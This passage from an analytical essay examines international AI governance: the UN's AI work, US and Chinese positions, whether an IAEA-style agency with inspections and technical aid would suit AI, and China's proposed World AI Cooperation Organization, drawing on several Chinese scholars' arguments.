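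The United Nations already does a lot of work on AI. Its 2025 survey of this work listed 729 projects across 53 organisations, 79 per cent more projects than the year before. More than 50 UN documents set norms relevant to AI, on subjects from ethics and data to the laws of war. Some have influenced national decisions. Colombia's Constitutional Court cited UNESCO's ethics recommendation when it ruled on judges' use of generative AI, and Tanzania says the same document shaped its national AI strategy.

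Jiang and Jiang describe several weaknesses that make the number of United Nations projects a poor measure of its authority. The UN has no department dedicated to coordinating AI governance, so its organisations duplicate each other's work and compete. Most of its rules on AI are voluntary, and it has no clear policy on how binding treaties, such as the ban on biological weapons, apply to AI. It also tends to avoid the hardest subjects because it seeks consensus among so many members.

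The first of these complaints is an argument for some kind of central office, though one that coordinates rather than inspects. Feng and Zhang report that the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI studied a stronger model, a regulatory mechanism based on the IAEA. They date the body to 2024, but it began work in October 2023, as Jiang and Jiang state. In its final report, in September 2024, the body proposed a network for building AI skills and a global fund for AI, but did not recommend a new agency.

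American opposition is a larger obstacle than duplication. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy chief, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. Jiang and Jiang, who recount his statement, see it as unilateralism that serves American dominance. Whatever the motive, an agency that could not enter American data centres would miss much of the world's most advanced AI.

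The two countries had been closer a year earlier. The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, and China sponsored the second, in July, on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Both passed by consensus, but neither restricted what its sponsor could build. The two countries can apparently use the United Nations to promote AI more easily than to limit it.

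Jiang and Jiang are less critical of China. They describe its initiatives at length and credit it with supporting the United Nations, but they do not ask whether Beijing would accept binding UN rules for Chinese developers. A "main channel" without the power to command suits a leading AI country because it gives that country influence over the discussion while barely limiting its freedom.

### Would latecomers race to beat the rules?

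Su and Jia also object to the nuclear model on grounds of fairness, warning that latecomers would rush ahead before NPT-style rules took effect. Each government that did so would give the others another reason to hurry, so plans for an agency meant to slow a race might start one before the agency opened.

The argument is logical, but Su and Jia give no example of a country that has sped up its AI programme for this reason. Governments also have many other motives to hurry, including economic growth and fear of rivals, so it would be hard to tell how much the memory of the NPT influenced them.

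The NPT partly avoided this problem because its cut-off date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so racing to qualify was pointless. A past date would work less well for AI because no single test divides countries with advanced AI from those without it. A country that qualified with the best model of 2026 might also find that model obsolete two years later.

A fairer design would apply the same limits to everyone. Li's red lines do this because they depend on what a model can do, not on which country made it. This removes the reward for qualifying early, but companies that had trained powerful models before a limit took effect would still have some advantage, since they would probably keep those models and the chips and experience they had gained.

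The objection also applies more to the NPT than to the IAEA. The agency's Statute does not divide countries into those that may have nuclear weapons and those that may not, so governments could create an AI agency without copying the treaty's two classes. They would still have to keep the leading countries from writing all the rules. Gui cites a count of AI ethics documents in which the United States had 21, the European Union 19, Britain 13 and Japan four, while developing countries had little say.

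China is an unusual advocate for latecomers. In his July interview, Xue said that perhaps only China and the United States have the resources to develop frontier large models. If governments barred newcomers today, China would not be excluded. It might still object, because a freeze would preserve any American lead and anger the developing countries whose support Beijing seeks.

### Aid in return for inspection

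The IAEA's promise of technical aid partly answers the fairness objection, because it gives countries without advanced technology a reason to join. Chinese scholars and officials already want similar aid for AI. Gui proposes that the leading countries provide poorer ones with computing power, software, data and training. Li wants more investment in poorer countries' data centres. Jiang and Jiang report that since its 2024 resolution, China has published a plan for building AI skills, worked with Zambia to form a group of supportive countries at the United Nations, and held three training workshops, the first in Shanghai. Chinese and Pakistani institutions have also set up a joint laboratory for AI in farming.

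These scholars could cite the IAEA as a precedent for such help, but they generally don't, perhaps because the nuclear analogy is associated with restrictions. Beijing would find an agency that trained doctors and engineers in many countries a more attractive model than one that sent inspectors to a few.

The IAEA pays for most inspections from its regular budget, to which all members must contribute, but it funds technical aid mainly from voluntary contributions. Developing countries have long complained that this makes aid less secure. Chinese scholars who want an AI agency to help poorer countries would need to say who must pay, and Jiang and Jiang's examples mostly depend on a donor's goodwill.

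A country that accepts the IAEA's help may also have to accept some inspection. An AI agency could do something similar if it ran a shared data centre for countries that could not afford their own. It could see how much computing power each user took and refuse to train a dangerous model, without needing a new inspection treaty.

But such an agency would monitor the wrong countries. Those that needed its computers would be the least able to build a frontier model, while American and Chinese companies would keep training models in their own data centres. This would repeat the inequality that Su and Jia dislike in the NPT, because weak countries would be inspected while strong ones only made promises. Aid can persuade poorer countries to join, but only an agreement between the United States and China could open the most important data centres to inspection.

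### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025, is closer to the IAEA's aid work than to its inspections. Xue calls it a "complete misconception" that the organisation would replace the United Nations. He says the United Nations has legitimacy because almost every country belongs to it, while the new body would turn shared ideas into practical action. He mentions no inspectors or power to punish members.

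He expects help for developing countries to benefit both sides. Chinese companies would build infrastructure and install AI systems abroad on commercial terms, and they might bring home uses their customers invented. This is closer to trade promotion than to the IAEA's aid programme, although customers could gain from it too. His interviewer gave the example of Amharic, an Ethiopian language that Chinese AI systems support.

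*People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper and Xue advises China's cabinet, so the interview is a good guide to how Beijing wants other countries to see the organisation. It is less useful for judging whether the organisation will help or weaken the United Nations. Jiang and Jiang warn that bodies outside the UN system, such as the OECD, compete with the UN for governments' attention. By the same reasoning, a Chinese-led organisation could do the same, even if its founders intend it to complement the UN.

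The organisation could do useful work without the United States, such as training engineers in Ethiopia, which does not require American consent. But if it took on inspections while the United States stayed outside, China would be opening its data centres to foreign inspectors and its main rival would not.
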